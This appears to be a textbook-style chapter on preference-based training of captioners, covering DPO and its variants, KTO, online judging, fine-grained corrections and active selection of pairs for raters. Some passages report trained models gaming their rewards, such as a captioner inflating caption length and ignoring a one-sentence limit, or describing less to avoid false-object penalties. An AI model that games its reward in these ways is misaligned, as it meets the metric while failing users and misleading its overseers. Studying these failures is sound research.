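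### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, p = p₀ e^(r/β) / Z. Nobody can compute Z for a real captioner, because it is a sum over every possible caption.

The first step is to solve the formula for the reward:

r = β log(p / p₀) + β log Z

For the fruit stall with β = 0.5, the best policy gives caption A ("fruit on a market stall") a probability of 0.459, up from 0.2. The first term is 0.415 and the second is 0.485, which add up to A's reward of 0.9. For C ("the best fruit in the world"), the terms are −0.385 and 0.485, which add up to its reward of 0.1.

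The second step is to put these rewards into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between them. Because β log Z is the same for every caption of one image, it cancels:

P(A over C) = σ(β log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β log(p(C) / p₀(C)))

In the example, the difference is 0.415 + 0.385 = 0.8, the same as 0.9 − 0.1.

Finally, the captioner being trained replaces the unknown best policy, and training minimises −log P over the rater's choices. The quantity β log(p / p₀) acts as the caption's reward, so Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. Computing the loss requires only the probabilities of two stored captions under the captioner and under its frozen copy.

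Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred caption and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β × (1 − P). A less expected choice therefore causes a larger change, as it does when fitting a reward model. The researchers found that a model can degenerate without this weighting.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training makes an output more likely only if it wins comparisons more often than the current model implies. If 69% of raters prefer A to C, the difference in implicit reward settles at 0.8, since σ(0.8) = 0.69. If there is only a single judgement, in favour of A, then A has won every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and C's probability heads towards zero.

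### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the log contains one comparison for the fruit stall, in which a rater preferred A to C. Nobody has judged B ("types of fruit").

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| A gains | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.405 |
| A loses | 0.10 | 0.8375 | 0.0625 | 0.405 |

The loss depends only on how much A has gained relative to C. In the second row, A's probability has doubled and C's has halved. In the third, A's has halved and C's has fallen to an eighth of its starting value. Both changes multiply the ratio of A to C by four, so the loss is the same, even though in the third row the preferred caption has become less likely and an unjudged one is now the most likely.

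This does little harm with the ratings from the earlier example, because B is rated 0.5 and the expected rating still rises from 0.38 to 0.515. If B were a false caption rated 0, the expected rating would fall to about 0.10.

The outcome of training depends on how the network connects the captions. If each caption's logit could change independently, the update would raise A's, lower C's by the same amount and leave B's unchanged. A would then have a probability of 0.42 when the loss reached 0.405. But the captions' logits depend on shared parameters. Suppose a single parameter controls how plainly the captioner writes, and raising it by one unit adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's and subtracts 1 from C's. Training on the preference for A over C raises this parameter, which increases B's logit the most because B is the plainest caption. When the loss reaches 0.405, A's probability has fallen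 to 0.13 and B's has risen to 0.79.

### Preferred outputs that become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. They produced it by training models on a single prompt with two one-word answers. In every run, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21. When the small language model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as "yes".

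The analysis resembles the one-parameter example. The network represents each word as a vector, and training favours words that lie in the direction from the rejected word to the preferred one. Anything the two words share cancels out. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so the difference between them may have little to do with saying no.

The team then trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%.

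Displacement also occurs with ordinary summaries. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained the same model on pairs of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its output with the starting model's. The trained model won 51.8% of the time after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar fall in the likelihood of preferred outputs in held-out test data.

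Pipano and colleagues offer an explanation. DPO's derivation assumes a penalty on changes to the probability of every possible output, but the loss contains only the judged outputs. They prove that a penalty covering only the judged outputs leads to the same loss. Under that weaker penalty, probability can move to unjudged outputs without being penalized. If an unjudged output should receive at least as high a reward as the judged ones, the best policy gives every judged output, preferred or not, at most 37% of its reference probability.

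Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *SynPO* that the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected video captions both fell during DPO. The captioner improved quickly at first, then became worse than one trained only by likelihood. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to a cause that is especially relevant to captions. Both captions in a pair often name the same objects correctly, so lowering the probability of the rejected caption can also lower the probability of correct words that the preferred one needs.

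### Remedies

Many remedies change the loss. The table lists the values several of them give for the fruit stall with β = 0.5. These values can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | At the start | A gains (0.40) | A loses (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| IPO | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| DPO with a likelihood term for A, weight 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.497 | 0.636 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 5 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 1.343 |
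| SquaredPO | 0.693 | 0.351 | 0.0005 |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap, which here means increasing the odds of A against C by a factor of 2.7. This stops the gap from widening indefinitely, but the loss still depends only on the ratio of A to C, and Razin's team saw displacement with IPO too. Adding a likelihood term penalises a fall in A's probability. DPO-Positive applies a penalty only when the preferred caption's probability drops below its reference value.

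SquaredPO, from Pipano's team, divides β by p / p₀ separately for each caption, so the pull back towards the reference grows as a caption becomes less probable. In the summarisation test, its win rate stayed near 51% through all four passes, and only 4.21% of the preferred summaries whose probability fell at first kept falling. The formula doesn't rule out the bad outcome, though, because its loss is almost zero in the table's last column. It may help mainly because the updates become small after a modest drop in the rejected caption's probability. DPO did just as well when training stopped after one pass.

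Once the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs reaches a target, Huang's team weakens the training signal that makes the rejected output less likely, but not the one that makes the preferred output more likely. The target grows with the length of the two texts. After training on about 320,000 machine-made pairs, including captions, the method generally scored higher than DPO and four of its variants on tests of image understanding.

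Developers can also filter the training data. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the network's internal representations of the two outputs are. Pairs with high scores caused the largest falls in the preferred output's likelihood, while the number of edits separating the two texts barely predicted these falls. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusals more than adding a likelihood term did.

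Some independent tests found little benefit from changing the loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants with plain DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better after correction for 20 comparisons. The best averaged 53.9% to DPO's 49.8%, but with five runs per variant, the study could easily have missed a real gain of that size. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO and three other methods had no consistent advantage over DPO in writing product reviews. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training with a likelihood term largely prevented preferred outputs from losing probability, but performance on other tasks still got worse.

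Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a related limit for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If training improves the model on inputs where the reference model was poor, it must also move the model away from the ideal on inputs where the reference was already ideal. These losses apply the same pull towards the reference on every input, regardless of how good the reference is there.

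A cautious developer would start with plain DPO, a low learning rate and a single pass over the data, and would log the probability of the preferred captions. If that probability falls, the developer would then read the model's new captions, because the probability can fall without the captions getting worse.

### Single ratings without pairs

DPO needs two outputs for the same input, but many logs have only one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each output. It is named after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

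In KTO, the reference point z is β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model. With s for an output's implicit reward, the loss is

1 − σ(s − z) for a good output, and 1 − σ(z − s) for a bad one

so training pushes good outputs above the reference point and bad ones below it.

If A is labeled good and C bad, KTO's average loss starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.414 for the policy in which A's probability rises and to 0.433 for the one in which A's probability falls, whereas DPO gives both policies the same loss. KTO counts the fall in A separately, so a larger fall in C only partly makes up for it. This protection is weak, because even the policy that makes A less likely has a lower loss than the starting point.

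KTO also gives surprising labels less weight than DPO does. If an output labelled good is 3 below the reference point, its update has a weight of about 0.05 × β. DPO gives a pair that the model misranks by the same amount a weight of about 0.95 × β. Wrong labels therefore do less damage in KTO, but the model may also learn too little from difficult examples whose labels are right.

To use KTO on captions with average scores, such as those in Caption-Quality, a developer would have to choose a threshold for "good" and give up the distinction between 0.6 and 0.9. In the video experiments by Dang and colleagues, KTO did slightly better than DPO (2.27 against 2.23 on the main test), but its labels came from the same pairs DPO used, so the comparison doesn't show how KTO performs on single ratings.

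### Judging new pairs during training

DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, but the loss works equally well on new ones. Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed an online version in 2024:

1. The current captioner writes two captions for each image in a batch.
2. A judge picks the better caption in each pair.
3. A DPO update trains the captioner on those choices, with the reference model still frozen.
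4. The updated captioner writes the next batch.

Guo's team used a language model as the judge. A developer using human judges would probably collect a few thousand judgements on the model's latest captions before each round of training.

Newly sampled pairs can correct the fault in the fruit-stall example. Once B has a probability of 0.8375, about 27% of new pairs compare it with A or C, and B starts to lose if it is bad. Another 70% contain two copies of B and provide no training signal. Sampling from the captioner only once, before training, isn't enough. In the refusal experiment, the answers came from the models themselves, but nobody judged the answers that later became more likely.

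### Video captions and machine-made preferences

In the following studies of video captioning, models supplied the preferences. In *AVC-DPO*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to write more detailed captions. They prompted it with a general request for a caption, then added instructions to describe either the spatial layout or the changes over time. A larger model from the same family scored the captions, and the team kept a pair only if the caption written with the added instructions scored more than 5 points higher. This left 711 spatial and 1,280 temporal pairs. Training used only the general request, so the model learned to give the detail without the extra instructions.

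The test was VDC, a benchmark in which a language model answers questions about a video from the caption alone. Average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 51.1% with the spatial pairs and to 47.7% with the temporal ones. Adding the spatial instructions to the prompt, without training, raised accuracy on background questions from 45.2% to 49.2%, while DPO raised it to 54.7%.

Some of the gain may come from length. The spatially trained model averaged 680 tokens per caption, and a longer caption can answer more questions. The model also exceeded the one-sentence limit when asked for a short caption. The judge's scores rewarded detail regardless of length, and no rater had said people wanted captions this long.

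For SynPO, Dang's team had AuroraCap, a video captioner, write ten captions for each of more than 10,000 videos. Qwen-Plus, a language model, scored each caption on its agreement with captions of short clips from the same video, the quality of its writing, and its agreement with the other nine captions. The highest- and lowest-scoring captions for each video formed a pair. Qwen-Plus worked from text alone, so if AuroraCap made the same mistake in captioning the clips and the full video, the mistake would raise the caption's score.

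SynPO also replaces DPO's loss with one that compares the geometric means of the two captions' token probabilities and adds a reward for the preferred caption's arithmetic mean. DPO rewards cutting a rejected caption's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05. Because SynPO uses a difference between averages, the first cut barely changes the loss, so there is less incentive to keep lowering the probability of captions that are already unlikely. SynPO also needs no reference model, which made training about 20% faster.

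| AuroraCap after | Score for detailed captions | CIDEr on VATEX |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.00 | 38.4 |
| Likelihood training | 2.18 | 39.2 |
| DPO | 2.23 | 39.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 2.30 | 41.1 |
| SynPO without the added reward | 2.35 | 42.1 |
| SynPO | 2.43 | 42.5 |

A language model scored detailed captions by comparing them with references. Likelihood training achieved most of DPO's gain. Across four other combinations of model and videos, DPO's advantage over likelihood training ranged from −0.02 to +0.06, while SynPO gained at least 0.2 every time. The comparison may be unfair to DPO, because Dang's team used a learning rate five times that of the original DPO paper and attributes the success of earlier DPO experiments partly to low learning rates.

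In *Captioning for Text-Video Retrieval via Dual-Group Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2025) took preferences from a model that matches videos with search queries, so that captions would help people find the right video. They also paired captions of different videos. DPO's derivation doesn't cover such pairs, because each video has its own normalizing constant Z and the two constants don't cancel. The researchers still report better retrieval.

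In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) built ranked chains of captions instead of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used human captions to write a detailed caption for each video, then added one visual error at a time. Each new caption keeps the previous caption's errors, so the order is known without a judge. They built 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections.

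A model can be trained on a chain of captions, ranked from best to worst, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The probability of a ranking is the probability that the best caption beats all the others, multiplied by the probability that the second beats those below it, and so on. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the correct order of three captions has a probability of 0.47 × 0.60 = 0.28. DPO replaces these rewards with implicit rewards, as it does for pairs.

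Without an added likelihood term, the models could no longer write captions. Captions that differ by one error may well be the kind of similar pairs that Razin's team warns about. With the term, a one-billion-parameter captioner scored 7.67 out of 10 for relevance on one of the collections, compared with 7.57 for DPO on the top two captions of each chain and 6.35 for likelihood training. Claude both made the chains and gave these scores.

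In the final test, people chose between captions for 100 videos in each comparison. When both models had learned from the chains, people preferred the ranking-trained model to the DPO model 56% of the time. If each video counts as one judgement, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The ranking-trained model won 61% of the time against a DPO model trained on captions with errors inserted in a single step, which is stronger evidence for combining chains with ranking than for ranking alone.

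## Comments, corrections and marked errors as feedback

Annotators can mark, explain or correct the mistakes in a caption. This gives training a more precise signal than a rating or a comparison, which doesn't show which words are wrong. But it can take longer, and annotators often disagree about which words are at fault.

### One false word in ten

Suppose a captioner describes a photograph of a dog as "a cat sitting on a sidewalk next to a street". Raters give the caption 0.2 and the baseline is 0.5, so all ten words get a weight of −0.3. The update changes each word's logit by that weight times (1 − p), where p is the word's probability at that point. If "cat" had a probability of 0.6 and "sidewalk" 0.5, the logit of "cat" changes by −0.12 and that of "sidewalk" by −0.15. The update penalizes "sidewalk", which is correct, more than "cat", which is wrong, because the captioner gave "sidewalk"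 a lower probability.

If an annotator marks "a cat" as the error, the program can apply the −0.3 to that phrase alone. The logit of "cat" still falls by 0.12, but the logit of "sidewalk" doesn't change. The logit of "dog", which has a probability of 0.3, rises by 0.09, but the logits of all the other alternatives to "cat" also rise in proportion to their probabilities. The mark shows where the error is but not what should replace it, while a comment such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat" gives both.

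### Turning comments into phrase rewards

That comment is an example from Ling and Fidler (2017), *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*. Their captioner has two linked networks. One plans the next phrase and the other writes its words, so each caption is already divided into phrases: (a cat) (sitting) (on a sidewalk) (next to a street).

Crowd workers first graded 9,000 captions and found errors in 5,150. In a second round, workers commented on 4,174 of those. They chose whether something needed replacing, adding or deleting, wrote a sentence about it, gave the type of mistake, highlighted the faulty words and typed a correction. Each comment could address only one phrase, and comments averaged eight words. In 2,999 of the 4,174 captions, something needed replacing. Nearly nine in ten of the comments on these captions identified the incorrect word, and about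 as many gave the correct one.

A comment refers to one particular caption, but the captioner generates new ones throughout training. Ling and Fidler therefore trained a second network to read a comment and a new caption, without the image, and label each phrase correct, wrong or not relevant. Given the comment about the dog, it should label "a dog" correct, "a cat" wrong and "on a sidewalk" not relevant. They trained this network on the workers' highlights and corrections.

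This network labelled 74.66% of held-out phrases correctly, which may be no better than always answering "not relevant". In a four-phrase caption with one mistake, three phrases are not relevant, so always giving that answer would score about 75% if the test counted every phrase.

The three labels become rewards of +1, −1 and 0, which the program weights and adds to a BLEU-based reward for the whole caption. The baseline is the reward of the greedy caption, calculated phrase by phrase. Suppose the greedy caption begins with "a cat", which earns −1, and a sampled caption begins with "a dog", which earns +1. Before weighting, the comment adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the advantage of "a dog" and does not change the advantage of the other phrases.

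To compare comments with additional captions, Ling and Fidler gave each captioner roughly the same amount of information about the 9,000 images. The score is a weighted sum of BLEU for runs of one to four words.

| Further training, per image | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 104.12 |
| Five human captions | 106.55 |
| Four human captions and comments | 107.67 |
| One human caption | 104.93 |
| One corrected caption, or a human one where no clean correction existed | 105.50 |
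| The same, with comments | 106.03 |

Replacing one of five human captions with comments raised the score by 1.12 points. The separate BLEU scores for the best captioner add up to only 107.2, so the real gain may be closer to 0.8. With one caption per image, about half of the 1.1-point gain came from the corrected captions and half from the comments. Feedback also took almost half as many keystrokes as writing captions, mainly because a good caption needed only one click.

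People preferred the captioner trained with comments to the one trained on human captions alone 52.3% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,800 independent choices. Reviewers for NIPS 2017 questioned whether the gains were statistically significant, and one noted that the captioners scored about 20 on four-word BLEU when leading systems reached about 30. Another pointed out that the method used highlighted phrases and error types as well as comments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the comments.

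### Correcting only the false parts

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators rewrote the false parts of a vision-language model's answers without adding comments. They produced about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Of the errors, 41% involved objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

The corrected and original answers serve as the preferred and rejected outputs for DPO. Everything before the first change has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels out of the loss. Later words may be identical too, but they follow different text, so their probabilities can differ and add noise. Yu's team therefore replaced each text's log-probability with a weighted average:

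(sum of log p over unchanged words + 5 × sum of log p over changed words) / (U + 5C)

Here U and C are the numbers of unchanged and changed words. If an annotator changes only "cat" to "dog" in the ten-word caption, that word gets 5/14 (36%) of the weight instead of 10%.

The team also trained the model on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with human answers. Annotators then checked 146 answers from each version:

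| Answers containing | Original model | VQAv2 only | VQAv2 and corrections, plain DPO | VQAv2 and corrections, weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 74.7% | 65.1% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| A false object | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| A false position | 16.4% | 17.1% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| A false number | 26.0% | 17.1% | 11.6% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline result, a 34.8% reduction, is the fall in the rate of false objects from 33.6% to 21.9%. On an automatic test of common objects, the share of descriptions that mentioned a false object fell by 75.8%, from 50.5% to 12.2%. VQAv2 accounted for half of the fall in answers with any false statement, but the corrections accounted for all of the improvement on objects and positions. The weighting made little difference overall, producing 81 faulty answers compared with 84 for plain DPO.

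Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrections reduced false statements about as much as 2,200 whole-answer comparisons. The comparisons came from another project, so some of that advantage may come from the data rather than the form of feedback.

### Letting a model do the rewriting

In newer work, people often point out the faults and a model rewrites the text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in answers about long documents and gave their reasons. Llama 3.1, which had written the answers, then revised the disliked passages one at a time. Each revision formed a preference pair with the version before it, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

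Based on human judges' choices, the model trained on these pairs is estimated to beat one trained on 277 ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time (95% interval 51% to 81%). CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant of DPO because the plain version could fail badly on pairs this similar, as work by Razin's team suggests.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked trained experts to critique machine-written video captions. A model used each critique to revise the caption, and the expert edited the critique until the revised caption was accurate. The team collected about 20,000 sets, each with an original caption, a critique and a revision, and trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on about 15,000 of them. Training it to write critiques and to recognise the better caption, as well as to write captions, raised its four-word BLEU score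 from 12.0 to 18.2.

The benefit depended on the quality of the critiques. Using another model to insert errors into them gave a score of 12.1, about the same as without critiques. Removing a necessary correction gave 12.5, and removing the suggested fixes gave 13.4.

Some teams have also replaced the annotators with models. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4V scored and revised answers sentence by sentence, although the researchers warn that its feedback may also contain false statements. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) describes a detector that flags false statements and a model that rewrites them. An optional critic then checks whether the rewrite removed correct details or changed too much.

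### Penalties that make descriptions shorter

A captioner can avoid false statements by describing less. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-VL, trained on-policy with one reward for each whole description. When the reward only penalised false objects, they fell to 4% of the objects mentioned, but the model also left out many real ones. When the reward combined accuracy and coverage, the false share rose to 17% instead.

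Their alternative gives each part of a sentence its own reward. A part that mentions any object that isn't in the image gets a penalty, and one that correctly names new objects gets a positive reward. Parts that name no objects get a small penalty, which discourages filler. The rewards are based on labels for 5,000 images. A vision-language model labelled 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each image, and people checked samples of the labels.

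After this training, the share of false objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and the share of real objects that the descriptions covered rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. On the separate AMBER benchmark, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the false share barely changed (4.9% to 4.8%). Rewarding each object separately was less stable and increased both coverage and false objects, so finer-grained rewards aren't always better. The method checks only objects, and object errors were less than half of those that Yu's annotators corrected.

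### Time, agreement and missing words

In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, most of them translation students, marked errors in some German translations of TED talks and corrected others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds more on average.

| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.201 | 0.542 |
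| Annotators' agreement with themselves | 0.522 | 0.820 |
| Sentences left unchanged | 26.2% | 0.3% |

These alphas measure agreement only on the share of words that annotators marked or changed in each sentence. Two people who each marked a different word would therefore count as agreeing, so agreement on the location of errors could be lower still. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact passages, although annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47). They argue that annotators mention only some of the faults they would recognise, so unmarked text may still be wrong.

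Kreutzer and colleagues gave marked words a reward of −0.5 and all others +0.5, which also rewards errors that the annotator missed. Ling and Fidler gave zero reward to phrases that a comment didn't address, which is safer.

Marking adds little time when annotators have to read long texts anyway. CH-Wang's annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone. For a short caption, typing a correction probably makes up a larger share of the work.

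Annotators can't mark words that are missing. If a caption leaves out the dog's leash, there is no false phrase to mark, and a reward for individual phrases can help only if the captioner later mentions the leash. Ling and Fidler's workers said something was missing in 334 of the 4,174 captions, or 8%. The share would probably be higher for long descriptions, which people expect to be complete. An interface therefore needs a way to report omissions, such as the written critiques from Cen's experts.

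### Corrections as new reference captions

A corrected caption can also serve as a reference for likelihood training. Cen and colleagues found that this worked better than using it in a preference pair. Likelihood training had a BLEU score of 12.0, compared with 9.0 for DPO and 8.8 for the weighted method from *RLHF-V*. BLEU favours likelihood training here, because it measures similarity to the same kind of caption that the model learned to imitate.

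CH-Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Likelihood training on the final rewrites barely changed the model's human-judged score (from 1383 to 1377), while training on pairs raised it to as much as 1634. Llama wrote the rewrites itself, so they probably contained little that was new for it to imitate. Cen's captions, by contrast, averaged about 400 words and followed detailed guidelines developed with film professionals, a style that Qwen3-VL rarely produced before training.

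New references shouldn't include details that the captioner can't detect in the image. When Yu and colleagues trained their corrected model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of answers containing a false statement rose from 55.5% to 75.3%.

Corrections that add missing information, or rewrite much of the caption in a style the captioner should adopt, are more useful as reference captions than in preference pairs. If an annotator only adds "on a leash", a pair would treat the original caption as rejected even though everything in it was true. Unnecessary edits also do less harm in a reference, because they teach another acceptable wording, while a pair would penalise the original one. Kreutzer's annotators changed almost every sentence when asked to correct, including many that were already fine. Pairs are better suited to corrections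 that replace a few false words and leave the rest alone.

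## Choosing which outputs to send to raters

People can rate, compare or correct only a small share of the captions a captioner could write. Developers usually pick these captions at random. In active selection, they choose the captions on which they expect human judgements to teach the model most. This could save a lot of money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of comparisons for training reward models, puts the cost of one human comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, so 200,000 comparisons would cost $20,000 to $140,000.

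Researchers disagree about how much selecting outputs can reduce that cost. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of 200,000. A month later, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage over random selection.

### Which images, and which captions

A developer has to choose which images to show raters and then a pair of captions for each image. If the captioner writes nearly the same caption every time, comparing any two captions provides little information, so it is better to skip the image. If the captions vary, the choice of pair matters more. Sixteen captions of one image form 120 possible pairs.

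*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) tested the choice of prompts and the choice of output pairs separately, using a small language model that completed film reviews. One test selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with a single pair of outputs. The other kept 175 prompts fixed and selected one pair from eight outputs for each. Both kinds of selection gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than an arbitrary choice, although the reward came from a sentiment classifier.

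### Entropy and predicted gaps

Prompt entropy is a rule for choosing inputs. The developer samples several captions for an image and averages −log p, where p is each caption's probability. The average is high when the captioner spreads its probability over many captions. The fruit stall's three captions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its entropy is 1.03 nats. If the captioner wrote one caption 98% of the time and the other two 1% of the time each, the entropy would be 0.11 nats.

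A captioner can have high entropy on an image because it has many ways to word the same description, so high entropy doesn't mean that the captions differ in quality. Longer captions also tend to have higher entropy, since every extra word adds to −log p. Without a correction for length, the rule tends to select images that need long descriptions.

A developer can choose pairs of outputs by their predicted reward gap, which is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two outputs. Researchers disagree on whether to prefer large gaps or small ones. Oh's team and *CoAct* (2026) both follow 2024 work by Muldrew and colleagues, but Oh's team selects the pairs with the largest gaps, while *CoAct* describes a rule that selects the pairs with the least certain outcome.

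Asking raters to compare captions with similar rewards gives more information about the reward model's accuracy, because their answers are hard to predict. When the rewards are far apart, raters make fewer mistakes, and the policy gets a clearer example of what to do and what to avoid.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate gaps between outputs that the network represents differently. The Bradley–Terry model shows why. If a single feature determines the reward, the information in one comparison is proportional to

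P × (1 − P) × d²

where P is the probability that the rater prefers the first caption and d is the difference between the captions in that feature. Two near-identical captions have a P of 0.5, which maximises P × (1 − P), but their d is almost zero. Very different captions have a large d, but P is so close to 0 or 1 that the answer is no surprise. The product is greatest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where raters choose the better caption 92% of the time.

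### Disagreement within an ensemble

A single reward model can't show whether a prediction of 0.5 means that people are evenly split or that the model hasn't learned what they prefer. An ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same judgements but starting from different random values, can separate the two. Suppose that four ensemble members predict how likely raters are to prefer the first caption in each pair:

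| Pair | Predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a sidewalk" or "a dog on a pavement" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "a dog on a sidewalk" or "a brown dog sitting on a sidewalk near a parked car" | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Of the two pairs, only the short and detailed captions are worth sending to a rater. All four ensemble members predict an even split between "sidewalk" and "pavement", so another answer would change nothing. Their predictions differ for the short and detailed captions, perhaps because the judgements so far are consistent with a preference for either brevity or detail. If a rater picks the short caption, and the developer weights each member by the probability it gave to that answer, the average prediction for the short caption rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

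Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers themselves. The variance across the ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty. Selecting the pair with the highest variance is called infomax.

Double Thompson sampling concentrates on captions that might be the best. The developer draws one ensemble member at random and takes the caption with the highest reward under that member, then does the same with another random member. If both draws produce the same caption, the developer repeats the second draw. After a set number of failures, the developer picks the second caption at random.

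The rules can lead to quite different choices. Suppose a two-member ensemble gives these rewards to four captions of the fruit stall:

| Caption | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fruit on a market stall" | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| "crates of apples for sale" | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| "types of fruit" | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| "the best fruit in the world" | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

Infomax selects "types of fruit" and "the best fruit in the world", because member 1 gives the first caption a 95% chance of winning and member 2 gives it 12%. Both captions are poor, so the rater's answer may do little to improve the captioner. Double Thompson sampling compares "fruit on a market stall" with "crates of apples for sale", each of which one member scores highest. The largest gap in mean reward is between "fruit on a market stall" and "the best fruit in the world". Random selection gives each of the six pairs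 the same chance of being chosen.

### How many judgements selection could save

In theory, choosing carefully which pairs to send to raters can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many answers it takes to learn which output is better in every pair. They keep a confidence interval around each estimated reward difference. Once an interval lies entirely above or below zero, the order is settled, and more answers about that pair are unnecessary even if the interval is wide. Their simpler method therefore selects the pair whose interval half-width exceeds the size of the estimated difference by the most.

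Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the true reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small ε. Always selecting the pair with the most uncertain estimate takes on the order of d/ε² answers, while Zhao and Jun's method takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Training a captioner doesn't require the right order for every pair of outputs, though. In this example, about half of the 200 answers are used on two outputs that people like almost equally, and ordering those two correctly would barely improve the captions.

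Han and colleagues aim at the finished policy instead. They prove, under assumptions that large language models meet only approximately, that a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of comparisons. The matrix Σ describes how precisely the chosen pairs determine the model's parameters, and I describes how strongly those parameters affect the policy. (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Comparisons should therefore go where an error in the parameters would change the outputs most. A matching lower bound shows that no other way of learning from the same pairs could do better by more than a constant factor.

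In their simulations, the worst rule was to pick outputs in proportion to the starting model's probabilities, which is roughly what a developer does by sampling two captions and sending them to a rater. If the starting model strongly favours a few outputs, most of the ratings go to those outputs. Choosing uniformly among distinct candidates worked better.

### Early experiments

Active selection for text generators began with small interactive systems. *APRIL* (2018) learned from a user's choices between summaries of several documents, then used reinforcement learning to find a summary the user would like. Most of its users were simulated. The longer account, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), reports that earlier methods needed several thousand rounds of interaction even with perfect feedback. Its own method did better than the leading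 alternative with both simulated and real users.

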